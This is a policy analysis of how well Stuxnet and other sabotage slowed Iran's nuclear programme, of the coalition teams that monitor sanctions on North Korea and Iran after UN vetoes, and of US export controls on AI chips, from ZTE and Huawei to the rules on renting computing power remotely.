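The 11 disconnected cascades held 1,804 centrifuges, though some of these may not have been broken. Albright and colleagues estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, out of a peak of 8,692 installed at the plant. Zetter (2011) gives later estimates of 1,000 to 2,000 replaced over a few months, based on footage from IAEA cameras outside the cascade halls. Normal breakage would have been about 800 a year, or 200 in three months, so even the lowest estimate is several times the usual rate. The inspectors could not ask what had happened, because their job was to track nuclear material, not equipment failures.

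It is less certain that Stuxnet was the cause. The code contained a motor speed almost identical to the IR-1's design speed, and Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, said in November 2010 that hostile software had caused problems in "a limited number of our centrifuges". But Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used the motor controls the code was written to target, and separate safety systems might have saved some machines. A bad batch of parts could also explain the breakage, though not why the module ran well for months first. The group concluded only that Stuxnet was "a reasonable explanation".

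### Weeks, months or years

Production of enriched uranium rose while the centrifuges were breaking. Albright and colleagues found that output increased significantly between November 2009 and February 2010 and stayed at the higher rate for months, though still far below what the machines were designed to produce. Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kg in 2008 to 8,271 kg in 2013, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

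The table suggests how this was possible. By November 2009, two-thirds of the cascades in module A26 were not enriching uranium, and the other six were still enriching in February. Iran could lose many idle centrifuges without producing much less enriched uranium. Albright and colleagues suggest that the operators may also have replaced broken machines in the working cascades first. Still, in a sign of trouble, the plant needed more gas between February and August 2010 than before to make the same amount of enriched uranium.

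Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear program vary widely. Many accounts put the delay at one to two years, and the security company Kaspersky Lab suggested "five years or more", as Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?* reports. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, examined the IAEA data and found that the enrichment plant's performance had improved every year. She accepts that it might have improved faster without the attack, but says "it is evident that there was no setback".

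Barzashka compares Natanz with its own past. That is easy to check, but it can miss a delay, because the plant could have kept growing, only more slowly than it otherwise would have. The larger estimates compare Natanz with how it would have grown without the attack. That is the right comparison in principle, but it requires guessing how fast Iran would have expanded, when poor machines and trouble buying parts were also slowing it down.

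The estimated delay also depends on how one measures it. If 1,000 of 8,700 working centrifuges stood idle for a year, the plant would lose about 11% of its output for that year, or six weeks' worth of enriched uranium. Measured by how long Iran took to get back to its earlier number of machines, the delay would be a year. Someone who thought Iran had been about to fill the halls at Natanz, which had room for 50,000 centrifuges, could estimate a delay of several years.

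For judging how soon Iran could have made a bomb, the amount of enriched uranium matters more than the number of centrifuges, so the low estimates are more convincing. According to a report quoted by the newspaper Dawn, Stuxnet slowed the expansion of the plant but did not "even delay" the build-up of enriched uranium.

Barzashka argues that the attack may have benefited Iran. She says it made the Iranians guard their plants better and let them "progress quietly" while the world believed they had suffered a serious setback. The first point is plausible, but the second is weak because the IAEA reported Iran's output every quarter and any government could read the figures. Her argument about timing is stronger. As Firstpost reports, she thinks such an attack could have gained valuable time if Iran had been making weapons-grade uranium, but in 2009 it was not.

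Supporters of the operation say that it gave diplomacy more time. An opinion piece, The Christian Science Monitor's *The troubling Stuxnet effect*, argues that the delay lasted long enough for negotiators to reach the 2015 deal, although it denies that Stuxnet pushed either side to negotiate. This is hard to believe because the interim deal came nearly four years after the breakage, when Iran had about twice as many centrifuges as before the attack. A better argument is that the United States wanted to prevent Israel from bombing Natanz, as Israel was proposing to do. If a secret attack persuaded Israel to wait, it was useful even if Iran lost only a few weeks of uranium production.

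### A difficult and expensive weapon

Rebecca Slayton, who studies technology and security at Cornell University, estimates that the attack cost the attackers hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran tens of millions, though she calls these order-of-magnitude guesses (*Author's Response to Article Review 83*, 2017). The attackers' main expense was intelligence, she writes in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), because engineers keep much of what they know about running a plant in their heads, where hackers can't copy it. She estimates that the attack delayed Iran by less than three months.

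Slayton doubts that either side worried much about cost, even though Stuxnet sounds like a bad deal for the attackers. She estimates that Iran's nuclear programme was worth around $10 billion a year to each side, far more than either spent on Stuxnet.

The political scientist Jon Lindsay reached a similar conclusion in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013). He argues that Stuxnet was so complicated to build that such weapons mostly add a little to the power of already strong states. Many people had instead seen it as proof that weak states could now attack strong ones cheaply. Lindsay also thinks such weapons are most attractive when deterrence is working. The United States could sabotage Natanz partly because Iran had good reason to avoid an open war.

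In *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, Valeriano (2017) objects that Stuxnet is probably an outlier and a poor basis for general claims about cyber attacks. Slayton replies that she chose Stuxnet for its influence. The objection matters less for nuclear sabotage, because anyone attacking an enrichment plant would probably also face an isolated network and machinery that few outsiders understand.

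North Korea seems to have been harder still. The United States tried to use a version of Stuxnet there at about the same time and failed, according to a Reuters story in The Star, *US tried Stuxnet-style campaign against North Korea but failed* (2015). IEEE Spectrum's *Stuxnet-Style Virus Failed to Infiltrate North Korea's Nuclear Program* explains that US agents could not get physical access to the isolated computers. A writer at Lawfare warned that the story was "lightly sourced", but it fits Slayton's account because the attackers already had most of the software but lacked a person inside.

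### Before and after Stuxnet

Lindsay now prefers to see Stuxnet as one part of two decades of covert campaigns, according to a notice for a talk at the Hertie School in Berlin. Some of these campaigns used doctored components. For example, a foreign intelligence service reportedly sabotaged Turkish-made frequency converters, which control a centrifuge's speed, before they were installed in the pilot plant at Natanz. Albright and colleagues say the damage was limited.

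Export controls may have made the sabotage easier. The Institute for Science and International Security notes that frequency converters capable of running centrifuges are on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list. Iran therefore had to buy them through smugglers and kept changing suppliers. Buyers who cannot go to the manufacturer have more trouble checking what they are getting.

Later attacks were less subtle. In July 2020 an explosion wrecked a building at Natanz where Iran assembled new centrifuges, and Iran called it sabotage. In April 2021 a blackout hit the plant. Zetter, in *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*, explains that an ordinary power cut does little lasting harm, but this one apparently took out the backup power too, so the centrifuges could not slow down gradually. Two days later Iran announced that it would start enriching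 to 60%. Iran may have been looking for an excuse to do so, but the timing makes it hard to count the attack as a success.

Evidence of an older sabotage operation emerged in 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reported in April that SentinelOne, a security company, had found software from 2005 called Fast16, which falsified the results of precise calculations. In May another security company, Symantec, confirmed in *Fast16* that the software tampered with two engineering programs, and only when they were simulating explosions of the kind used to set off a nuclear weapon. Zetter's sources think the aim was to make engineers believe that a working design had failed.

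Albright thinks the target was Iran, though he cannot rule out North Korea or Syria. If he is right, somebody was spending heavily to disrupt Iranian weapons research two years after the date when American intelligence later said it had stopped. The code also supports up to ten versions of the software, which suggests that the attackers kept learning what their targets were using. At one point they added support for an older version after a newer one. Symantec suggests that the targets' engineers may have gone back to the older version because they suspected the software.

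Nobody has shown how much time Fast16's victims lost to it. It stayed out of public view for two decades, and SentinelOne's researchers, who had had the file since 2019, needed AI to help work out what it did. Other operations like it may well still be secret, possibly including some that did better than Stuxnet, so the known cases are a poor guide to how often sabotage works.

Since June 2025 the United States and Israel have mostly attacked Iran's programme openly. Israel also killed almost 20 nuclear scientists in the June 2025 war, along with many family members, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*. After the bombing the institute concluded that Iran had "no identifiable route" to producing weapons-grade uranium in its centrifuge plants, Israel National News reports. Stuxnet set the programme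 back far less. But the bombing did not settle what happened to the uranium Iran had already enriched, and inspectors have since lost track of it.

### What secrecy gains and loses

A secret attack needs no Security Council vote and no agreement among 27 governments, and the attackers do not have to defend it in court or say whether it was a lawful use of force. Deniability also makes it easier for the victim not to respond. Iran's leaders could play down the damage at Natanz, which would have been difficult if an American president had announced the attack on television.

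Sabotage is also useless as a threat if the saboteur stays silent. Sanctions come with a demand, and Iran can get relief by meeting it, at least in theory. But an engineer who thinks his centrifuges are badly made will try to make better ones, and has no reason to tell his government to negotiate. Sabotage can therefore delay a programme, but a state cannot use it to bargain unless the people running the programme know who is responsible and what would make the sabotage stop.

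Sabotage is also hard to keep secret. Stuxnet had to copy itself to reach computers that were not online, and it spread far beyond Iran. It came to light in 2010 after machines outside Natanz crashed. A documentary described in The Times of Israel's *Mutually assured cyber destruction?* blames Israel for using it too aggressively. Fast16 was designed to stay inside the target's network, which may be why it stayed secret so much longer. According to Zetter, exposure did help the attackers in one way, because Iranian engineers stopped trusting their own equipment.

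Once the code was public, anyone could study it. Albright and colleagues worried in 2010 that hostile countries would feel justified in attacking American power grids, perhaps with a modified copy of the code. Slayton thinks Stuxnet probably strengthened Iran's resolve to enrich uranium and encouraged it to develop its own cyber weapons. American prosecutors later charged seven Iranians over attacks on American banks that began in 2011, though banking sanctions had by then given Iran another motive. Lewis (2012) points out in *In Defense of Stuxnet* that armed forces had been using cyber attacks since the 1990s, so Stuxnet can hardly have given Iran the idea.

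The damage to inspections may be more serious. Whoever wrote Stuxnet knew things about the controls at Natanz that Iran had never told the IAEA, so the inspectors were probably not the source. But a government whose plants have been sabotaged will be wary of foreign inspectors and their cameras. After an attack on a centrifuge workshop at Karaj in June 2021, Iran kept the IAEA from replacing its cameras there for months and suggested that the saboteurs might have used the old ones. Outsiders know how many centrifuges broke in 2009 and 2010 largely because Iran was still letting the IAEA film and count them.

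## Coalition monitoring of North Korea and Iran after the vetoes

In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN Panel of Experts on North Korea, and the panel closed when its mandate ran out on 30 April. It had published 20 reports since 2010 and had recently begun investigating North Korean arms shipments to Russia.

That October, 11 governments set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to continue the panel's work outside the UN. The members are the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand. The team publishes evidence of who is breaking the UN sanctions on North Korea, but it cannot punish anyone and leaves it to governments, banks and employers to act. The founders did not need a Security Council vote because any government may publish what it knows. A similar group could report on smuggled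 AI chips.

### How the team works

The member governments supply information from their own files, and the team adds material from public sources. MSMT's third report, *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), explains that before publishing, the team warned 35 countries, nearly all of those it planned to name, that North Koreans were working there. The team then included any reply that contained new information or described what the government had done about the workers. It also offers to publicise the efforts of countries that investigate or send workers home. This gives a government that would otherwise ignore the team some reason to answer, if only to avoid embarrassment.

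| | UN panel, 2009–2024 | Monitoring team, since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | A Security Council resolution | A joint statement by 11 governments |
| Members | Experts from several countries, including China and Russia | The United States and ten partners |
| Requests for information | The Council urged all states to cooperate | No state has to answer |
| Reports | 20, two a year by the end | Three by September 2026 |

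Even the UN panel could not force a government to reply, because the Council had only urged states to cooperate. But ignoring its requests was harder to justify, because they came from the Council's own experts. According to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea)* (2026), some Council members feel that the monitoring team lacks the panel's authority. The briefing suggests that the team admit more members and say more about how it operates. The team's 11 governments themselves want the UN panel back "in the same strength and structure", according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT)*.

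### Shells, stolen cryptocurrency and workers abroad

The MSMT's first report, *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025), covers the arms shipments that the UN panel had been investigating. It estimates that Russian ships carried up to nine million artillery shells and rockets from North Korea in 49 shipments between January and mid-December 2024. North Korea also sent at least 100 ballistic missiles that year, along with more than 200 heavy guns, rocket launchers and other vehicles. Over 11,000 of its troops went to Russia in late 2024, and more than 3,000 followed in early 2025.

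In return, Russia supplied air-defence and jamming equipment, and more refined oil than the UN sanctions allow. It also gave North Korea data on how North Korean missiles performed, which the report says improved their guidance. This may be the most important finding for nonproliferation, because North Korea wants missiles that can carry its nuclear warheads.

The report attributes most of these figures to "an MSMT participating state", without naming it. Outsiders can check some of them. The Open Source Centre, a research group that works from public data, estimated that North Korea delivered 4.2 to 5.8 million rounds between August 2023 and March 2025. That is well below nine million, although the Centre's estimate covers a longer period. The two estimates may not conflict, because the Centre counted fewer types of ammunition and the government's figure of nine million is a maximum.

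The evidence for the missiles is better. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons used in wars, examined missile remains in Ukraine and found Korean lettering on the parts. Some were marked "113", which may stand for 2024 in North Korea's calendar. Russia and North Korea both confirmed the troop deployment in April 2025, a month before the report came out.

The second report, of October 2025, covered cyber theft and North Koreans who take remote IT jobs under false identities. It estimated that North Korea stole at least $1.65 billion between January and September 2025. Most of that came from the $1.5 billion theft that FATF also linked to North Korea. The report describes how these workers invent personas, get hired through brokers or stolen accounts, and move their pay through payment services and cryptocurrency dealers. A typical worker earns between $3,500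 and $10,000 a month, according to *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report*, published by 38 North, a website that specialises in North Korea.

38 North calls the report one of the most detailed accounts of North Korea's cyber operations, but finds it hard to use. It says the report treats IT workers as a branch of the country's hacking operation, although many may mainly do ordinary programming for pay. In 2024, people who were probably IT workers stole $62.5 million in cryptocurrency from an online game called Munchables, then struggled to move it, a problem professional hackers would presumably have planned for. 38 North also says that the report lists many ways of laundering money without showing how they connect. A bank regulator with a small staff therefore couldn't tell from it which middlemen to go after first.

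The third report came out on 16 September 2026. In 2017 the Security Council barred all countries from letting North Koreans earn income on their territory and gave them until 2019 to send existing workers home. The team estimates that 35,600 to 101,280 are still working in at least 17 countries, and that they earned North Korea $450 million to $800 million in 2025. China has 20,000 to 70,000 of them and Russia has 15,000 to 30,000. Some of those in Russia build military drones, and Russia has disguised others by giving them student visas. The North Korean government takes 80–90% of the workers' wages.

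These ranges are wide, and their exact-looking endpoints don't deserve much confidence. The Korea Times' *N. Korea denounces sanctions report as 'illegal,' calls overseas labor 'legitimate'* (2026) gave the number of workers as "around 100,000", the top of the range. The revenue estimates are also hard to reconcile with the reported wages. Dividing the low revenue estimate by the low number of workers gives about $12,600 each, and the two high figures give about $7,900. Yet the team says that the average worker in Russia earns $7,500 a year, and that wages in China can be much lower. Highly paid IT workers may account for the difference. The team is probably right that the trade is large and continuing, but its revenue figure is a rough guess.

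### Objections from North Korea and from analysts

North Korea called the team a US-backed "ghost group" (Hou, 2026, *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*). Its foreign ministry said the country sends workers abroad under treaties with other states, so no third party has a right to investigate. This argument is weak as long as the UN resolutions stand, because the UN Charter puts a state's duties under the Charter above its duties under other treaties. North Korea also rejects the resolutions themselves. But Russia and China both voted for the 2017 ban on North Korean workers, and although they claim that the sanctions on Iran have lapsed, they do not claim this about the resolutions on North Korea.

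38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring*, published before the team's first report, raises more serious concerns. The Russian and Chinese experts on the UN panel challenged weak evidence, which "made the final consensus more powerful". A finding that a Russian expert had accepted was harder to dismiss as Western propaganda, although Russia dismissed the panel's work that way too. But Russia and China had also used their seats on the panel and their power in the sanctions committee to keep their own companies' violations out of public reports, which they cannot do with the monitoring team.

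38 North also raised the concern that the 11 governments would go easy on Russia and China. Many of them trade heavily with China, and the United States was trying to arrange a ceasefire in Ukraine. The reports so far show little sign of such leniency. The first is about Russia's violations, and the third says that most of the workers are in China. But the team relies on its members' intelligence and can publish only what they agree to release, so outsiders cannot see what they left out.

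Another prediction was that neutral governments would mostly ignore the team, because its requests are not binding and cooperating could look like taking the West's side. Multinational companies would be more receptive, since they could lose access to Western banks if they hired or paid North Koreans by mistake. The same fear makes banks drop Iranian customers, and it does not depend on whether the Security Council has approved the report.

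The team has not been faster than the body it replaced. Its first report took seven months, and almost 11 months passed between the second and the third. Its advantage is that Russia cannot end it with a veto, though any of its members could leave. The most important member is the United States, and 38 North warned that President Trump might lose interest in enforcing sanctions if he wanted a deal with North Korea. The sanctions the United States imposed in October 2026 suggest that he had not lost interest by then.

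### Whether penalties follow

On 12 October 2026, less than four weeks after the third report, the EU added three people and four organisations to its North Korea sanctions list. The additions include Samolet, a Russian property developer accused of employing North Koreans on building sites in Vladivostok, and a North Korean technician accused of helping Russia use his country's missiles, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets alleged North Korea-Russia arms trade in expanded sanctions crackdown*. Ten countries outside the EU, including Serbia and Ukraine, promised to align their policies with the decision, according to The Brussels Times' *European unity tightens as non-EU nations back sanctions on North Korea* (2026).

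The United States followed on 28 October with sanctions on ten people and one organisation accused of helping North Korean IT workers get jobs at American companies (The Korea Times' *S. Korea, US, partners reaffirm N. Korea denuclearization goal, back sanctions enforcement* (2026)). Australia had imposed its own sanctions that month. In Global Affairs Canada's *Joint Statement on Democratic People’s Republic of Korea (DPRK) Sanctions* (2026), the 11 governments and the EU said these measures "build on" the team's reporting.

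This is good evidence of a connection but weaker evidence that the reports caused the sanctions. The United States, Australia and four EU members belong to the team, so they could have used the same intelligence without publishing it. The EU also needs unanimity, and it probably started preparing the October listings before the report appeared. The ten other European countries followed the EU's decision, which is better evidence that the sanctions can spread, but they may not have considered the team's reports.

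The reports may help more in the EU's courts, where listings of Iranian banks failed for lack of evidence that governments were willing to disclose. The EU can show a published report to a judge, and a listed company can answer it. How much this helps depends on the evidence in the report. A judge could examine a photograph of a missile part, but would probably give less weight to a figure from an unnamed government.

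The October statement mentions no prosecutions, and American prosecutors were already pursuing people who help North Korean IT workers before the team existed. In May 2024, for example, they announced charges against an Arizona woman who kept computers in her home to make the workers appear to be in the United States.

It is harder to show that any of this has cost North Korea money. China sent home 10,000 to 20,000 workers between 2023 and 2025, but about 10,000 new ones arrived between January 2025 and January 2026, and the team expects the number to grow. In reply to the October statement, North Korea said Western governments lack the "means and ability to prove the effectiveness of their sanctions", according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). North Korea is right on this narrow point, since nobody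 has measured how much it would earn without the sanctions. But the monitoring team is hardly to blame for the workers in China and Russia, since those governments could send them home and choose not to.

### The planned panel on Iran

On 1 October 2026, two weeks after Russia and China vetoed the UN panel on Iran, the United States announced plans for a substitute. Its ambassador to the UN, Mike Waltz, told the General Assembly that the United States would still press for a UN panel while "advancing an independent, multilateral panel", The National reports. The United States would form the new panel and invite others to join, but Waltz did not explain how it would work, according to JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel*. The panel does not appear to exist yet, and no other country seems to have announced that it has joined.

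That is not surprising after so short a time. The North Korea team was founded nearly seven months after the veto and published its first report 14 months after it. At the same pace, the Iran panel would start in April 2027 and publish its first report that November. France, which suggested such a team, is an obvious candidate to join, as are Britain and Germany.

An Iran panel would find it harder to persuade neutral governments because of the dispute over snapback. A government that does not want to investigate one of its companies could cite the Russian and Chinese view and say there is no violation to report. The panel would also have no recent UN investigation to take over, because the UN's Iran panel had no members.

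Its independence would also be in question. The United States has been at war with Iran and is running its own sanctions campaign, so critics will suspect that it wants evidence to support decisions it has already made. Waltz gave them more reason for suspicion when he said that Iran had exported arms to Russia, Venezuela and African countries, and that Russia had sent Iran fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles in late 2025. He may be right about all of it, but he stated as fact what he also said independent experts should investigate.

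The US Treasury already publishes a lot about Iran's front companies and the banks that serve them. A panel could add public endorsement from other governments that had seen the evidence. If only a few close allies join, the panel will add little to what the US can publish alone.

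## From Iran sanctions to the control of semiconductors

The United States developed some of its controls on AI chips while punishing two Chinese telecoms equipment makers, ZTE and Huawei, which American prosecutors accused of breaking US sanctions on Iran. ZTE nearly collapsed when it lost access to American components. Huawei could have its own chips made in Taiwan, so in 2020 the United States widened its export rules to cover those chips.

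### ZTE and the loss of American parts

ZTE sold Iran about $32 million of American goods between 2010 and 2016, according to ITPro's *ZTE pleads guilty to selling US tech to Iran*. The goods were telecoms equipment, not centrifuge parts, but the American embargo covered almost all trade with Iran. Benton Institute's *ZTE to Pay $892 Million to U.S., Plead Guilty* reports that the Commerce Department cut ZTE off from American components in March 2016, and that the company then came forward to negotiate. The department soon suspended the ban during the talks.

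A year later ZTE agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to break the embargo, obstructing justice and making a false statement. The combined penalty was $1.19 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *ZTE Corporation Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay Over $430.4 Million*. ZTE paid $892 million, about 28 times the value of the goods, and would owe the other $300 million only if it broke the settlement.

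ZTE had told the government that it had disciplined the employees responsible, or was about to, but it had given them bonuses, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018). On 15 April 2018 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, barred ZTE from the American supply chain for seven years (Akin Gump, *Commerce Department Signs New Agreement with ZTE Lifting Denial*, 2018). ZTE's phones and network equipment depended on American chips, and within a month the company had stopped its main operations.

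President Trump then said he was working with China's president, Xi Jinping, to get ZTE back into business. BIS lifted the ban in July, after ZTE paid another $1 billion and put $400 million in escrow under a settlement whose terms Iran Watch published. The ban frightened ZTE far more than the fine had. But the reprieve suggested that a company big enough to matter in trade talks might be able to get such a ban lifted.

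### Huawei's chip from Taiwan

In January 2019 American prosecutors charged Huawei and its chief financial officer, Meng Wanzhou, with deceiving banks about Skycom, a company that did business in Iran. They said that Huawei secretly controlled Skycom and that banks had unknowingly cleared Skycom's payments through the United States. Huawei pleaded not guilty. In May the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, citing the alleged Iran violations. American officials also feared that China could spy through Huawei's phone networks, so they might well have acted against the company without the Iran charges.

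The listing meant that American companies needed a licence to sell to Huawei. It did much less about chips that Huawei designed itself and had made abroad. One of these chips would have gone through three stages:

1. Huawei's engineers design the chip in China, using American design software.
2. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to its customers' designs, manufactures it in Taiwan. Some of the machines in the factory come from American companies.
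3. TSMC ships the finished chip to Huawei in China.

TSMC's chip contained few if any American parts and never entered the United States. American export rules usually cover a foreign-made product if controlled American content makes up more than 25% of its value, or 10% for shipments to a few countries. The chip fell below that limit, so TSMC could ship it without US permission.

Under a foreign direct product rule, the United States controls some foreign-made goods because of how they were made, regardless of what they contain. In May 2020 it widened a long-standing, narrow version of this rule to target Huawei. TSMC now needed an American licence if it used certain American software or equipment to make a chip designed by Huawei. In August BIS extended the requirement to chips designed by other companies if Huawei was going to buy or use them. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders in May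 and stopped shipping to it in September.

Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021, partly because it had sold its cheaper phone brand, Honor, which also needed the chips. The rule seriously damaged Huawei's phone business, but only about three years later, in 2023, Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made by SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer.

### Control over a chip and control over a company

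The foreign direct product rule and secondary sanctions both affect foreigners who deal with other foreigners, but the legal claims differ. A Malaysian company that the United States sanctions for selling pumps to a listed buyer may not have broken any American law. TSMC would break American law if it shipped Huawei's chip without a licence, because the United States claims jurisdiction over the chip. TSMC could face a fine or prosecution, as an American exporter would.

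This claim still applies after the chip's first sale. If the rule covers a foreign-made AI chip, it still covers that chip after somebody builds it into a foreign-made server, according to the National Law Review (2026). In May 2025 BIS went further and warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips "risks violating" American export rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). A company in Malaysia could therefore risk violating American rules by using a Chinese chip in its own data centre.

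Secondary sanctions don't follow goods in this way, but they can apply without an American connection. The Treasury could threaten to sanction a chip factory that used no American software, technology or equipment, even though the factory would be outside the foreign direct product rule.

In practice, TSMC complies for much the same reasons a bank does. The company needs American machines, spare parts and customers, and the United States could cut it off from all of them. The claim over the chip would be much harder to enforce without that threat.

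### Controls on all of China

On 7 October 2022 BIS extended its controls from particular companies to the whole of China. Exporters needed a licence to send China the most powerful AI chips or the equipment to make advanced chips, and BIS would presume against granting one. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, designs them in California, but TSMC makes most of them, so BIS again needed the foreign direct product rule to control them.

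BIS imposes these controls under an American law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and they do not enforce any international agreement. China never promised not to buy advanced chips, and no inspectors or Security Council resolution found that it had broken a commitment. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, by contrast, can cite the NPT when it refuses a sale. BIS said in *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) that it wanted to limit China's ability to make chips for advanced weapons and for AI with military uses.

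BIS measures a chip's power by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of about 15,832. The 2022 rule applied to chips with both a TPP of at least 4,800 and fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded by making versions with slower connections for China, the A800 and H800.

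In October 2023 BIS replaced its test of connection speed with one based on performance density, roughly a chip's TPP divided by its area, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains. BIS also required licences for more countries, to stop buyers from routing chips through them. It added 13 Chinese companies that work on AI chips to the Entity List, so foreign factories needed an American licence to send those companies the chips they had ordered, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

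Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits, and in April 2025 the United States restricted that too. Nvidia's engineers could design to each published threshold, much as a buyer of vacuum pumps can order one just below the thresholds on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list. But the tighter limits still reduced the chip's processing performance. The H20's TPP is about 2,370, or 15% of the H100's, although its fast memory makes it better at running AI models than you would expect from its TPP.

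The December 2024 package focused on what China needs to make its own AI chips. BIS added 140 entities to the Entity List, and China responded by banning exports of several minerals, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *BIS Further Targets China’s Ability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). BIS also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor (Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*). It added two foreign direct product rules, one for chipmaking equipment and one for certain companies on the Entity List.

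### The diffusion rule and its control on model weights

In January 2025, the Biden administration tried to control where AI chips went worldwide. Its AI diffusion rule divided countries into three groups. Close allies could buy chips almost freely, while China, Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy none. Dozens of countries in between, including India, Israel and Poland, had national limits on their total computing power. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares this system to wartime rationing.

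The rule also introduced a control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so a government that controls only chips can't stop a foreign company from using a model someone else trained. The control applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, unless the developer had published the weights. A new foreign direct product rule extended it to some weights produced abroad.

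Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the diffusion rule, but the Trump administration announced days earlier that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally removed the rule, including the control on weights, in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Nobody therefore knows how well that control would have worked.

### Licences for the H200

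In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China and that the US government would take 25% of the revenue, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump’s green light for Nvidia chip sales to China* (2025). The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, nearly seven times that of the H20, which his administration had restricted eight months earlier.

The Bureau of Industry and Security put the change into its rules on 15 January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaces the presumption against licences for China with case-by-case review for chips whose total processing performance is below 21,000 and whose memory bandwidth is below a set limit. To qualify, a company may send China at most half as many units of a chip as it has sold for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must also test the chips,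 and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely.

The new policy did not apply to data centres that Chinese companies owned in other countries. BIS still reviewed licence applications for those with a presumption of denial. On paper, Tencent therefore had a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Singapore.

BIS approved 879,000 chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million that sellers had asked to ship, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). More than 30% were for companies that the Pentagon considers linked to China's military, including 150,000 for Tencent. But a Commerce Department official told Congress in July that shipments had begun but were very few, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping the H200 to China.

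### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent time on them in another country. BIS had long advised that selling computing power was not an export, because the provider sent the customer no goods, software or technology. Chinese technology companies now lease about 65% of the data-centre capacity in Johor, a Malaysian state next to Singapore, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026).

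BIS restricted this on 19 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The H100's TPP is 15,832, so the limit is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) works out the limit for other chips too.

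| Chip | Approximate TPP | Number that exceeds the limit | BIS policy on licences for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 758 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 | Presumption of denial |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 | Presumption of denial |

The limit is low by the standards of AI companies. At 40% of their maximum speed, 758 H100s would have to run continuously for more than five years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the amount of training at which the diffusion rule would have controlled a model's weights. A Chinese company that rented 700 chips at each of several data centres to train one large model would still exceed the limit, because the centres would have to share the work and BIS adds up the capacity of centres that do.

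BIS also approved more than a thousand times as many chips for direct sale to China as the limit allows. The two policies are consistent if officials prefer sales they have reviewed to rentals they cannot see. BIS's announcement describes the remote-access rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign that the government was divided.

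Exporters must find out whom a data centre serves and who owns those customers. If the data centre won't say, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use. The FATF asks something similar of banks, which must identify the owners of their customers. The data centre also needs a licence if it later starts renting out restricted amounts of computing power from chips it already has. Centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one.

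BIS exempts computing power used only for systems that recommend products or content, such as those on shopping and social media sites. The text also doesn't cover chips in the United States, because nobody has exported them, so a Chinese company could apparently still rent them. To make smuggling harder, BIS now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company or its subsidiary.

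BIS also says that one form of renting has been illegal since 2023. An older rule covers chips exported "for an entity" based in China, and BIS now interprets this to include a foreign data centre in which a Chinese company uses more than half the computing power. It has told companies that broke the rule to report themselves. They have reason to feel misled, given BIS's earlier advice and its support for a bill, which Congress has not passed, to extend its powers to remote access.

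### Subsidiaries of listed companies

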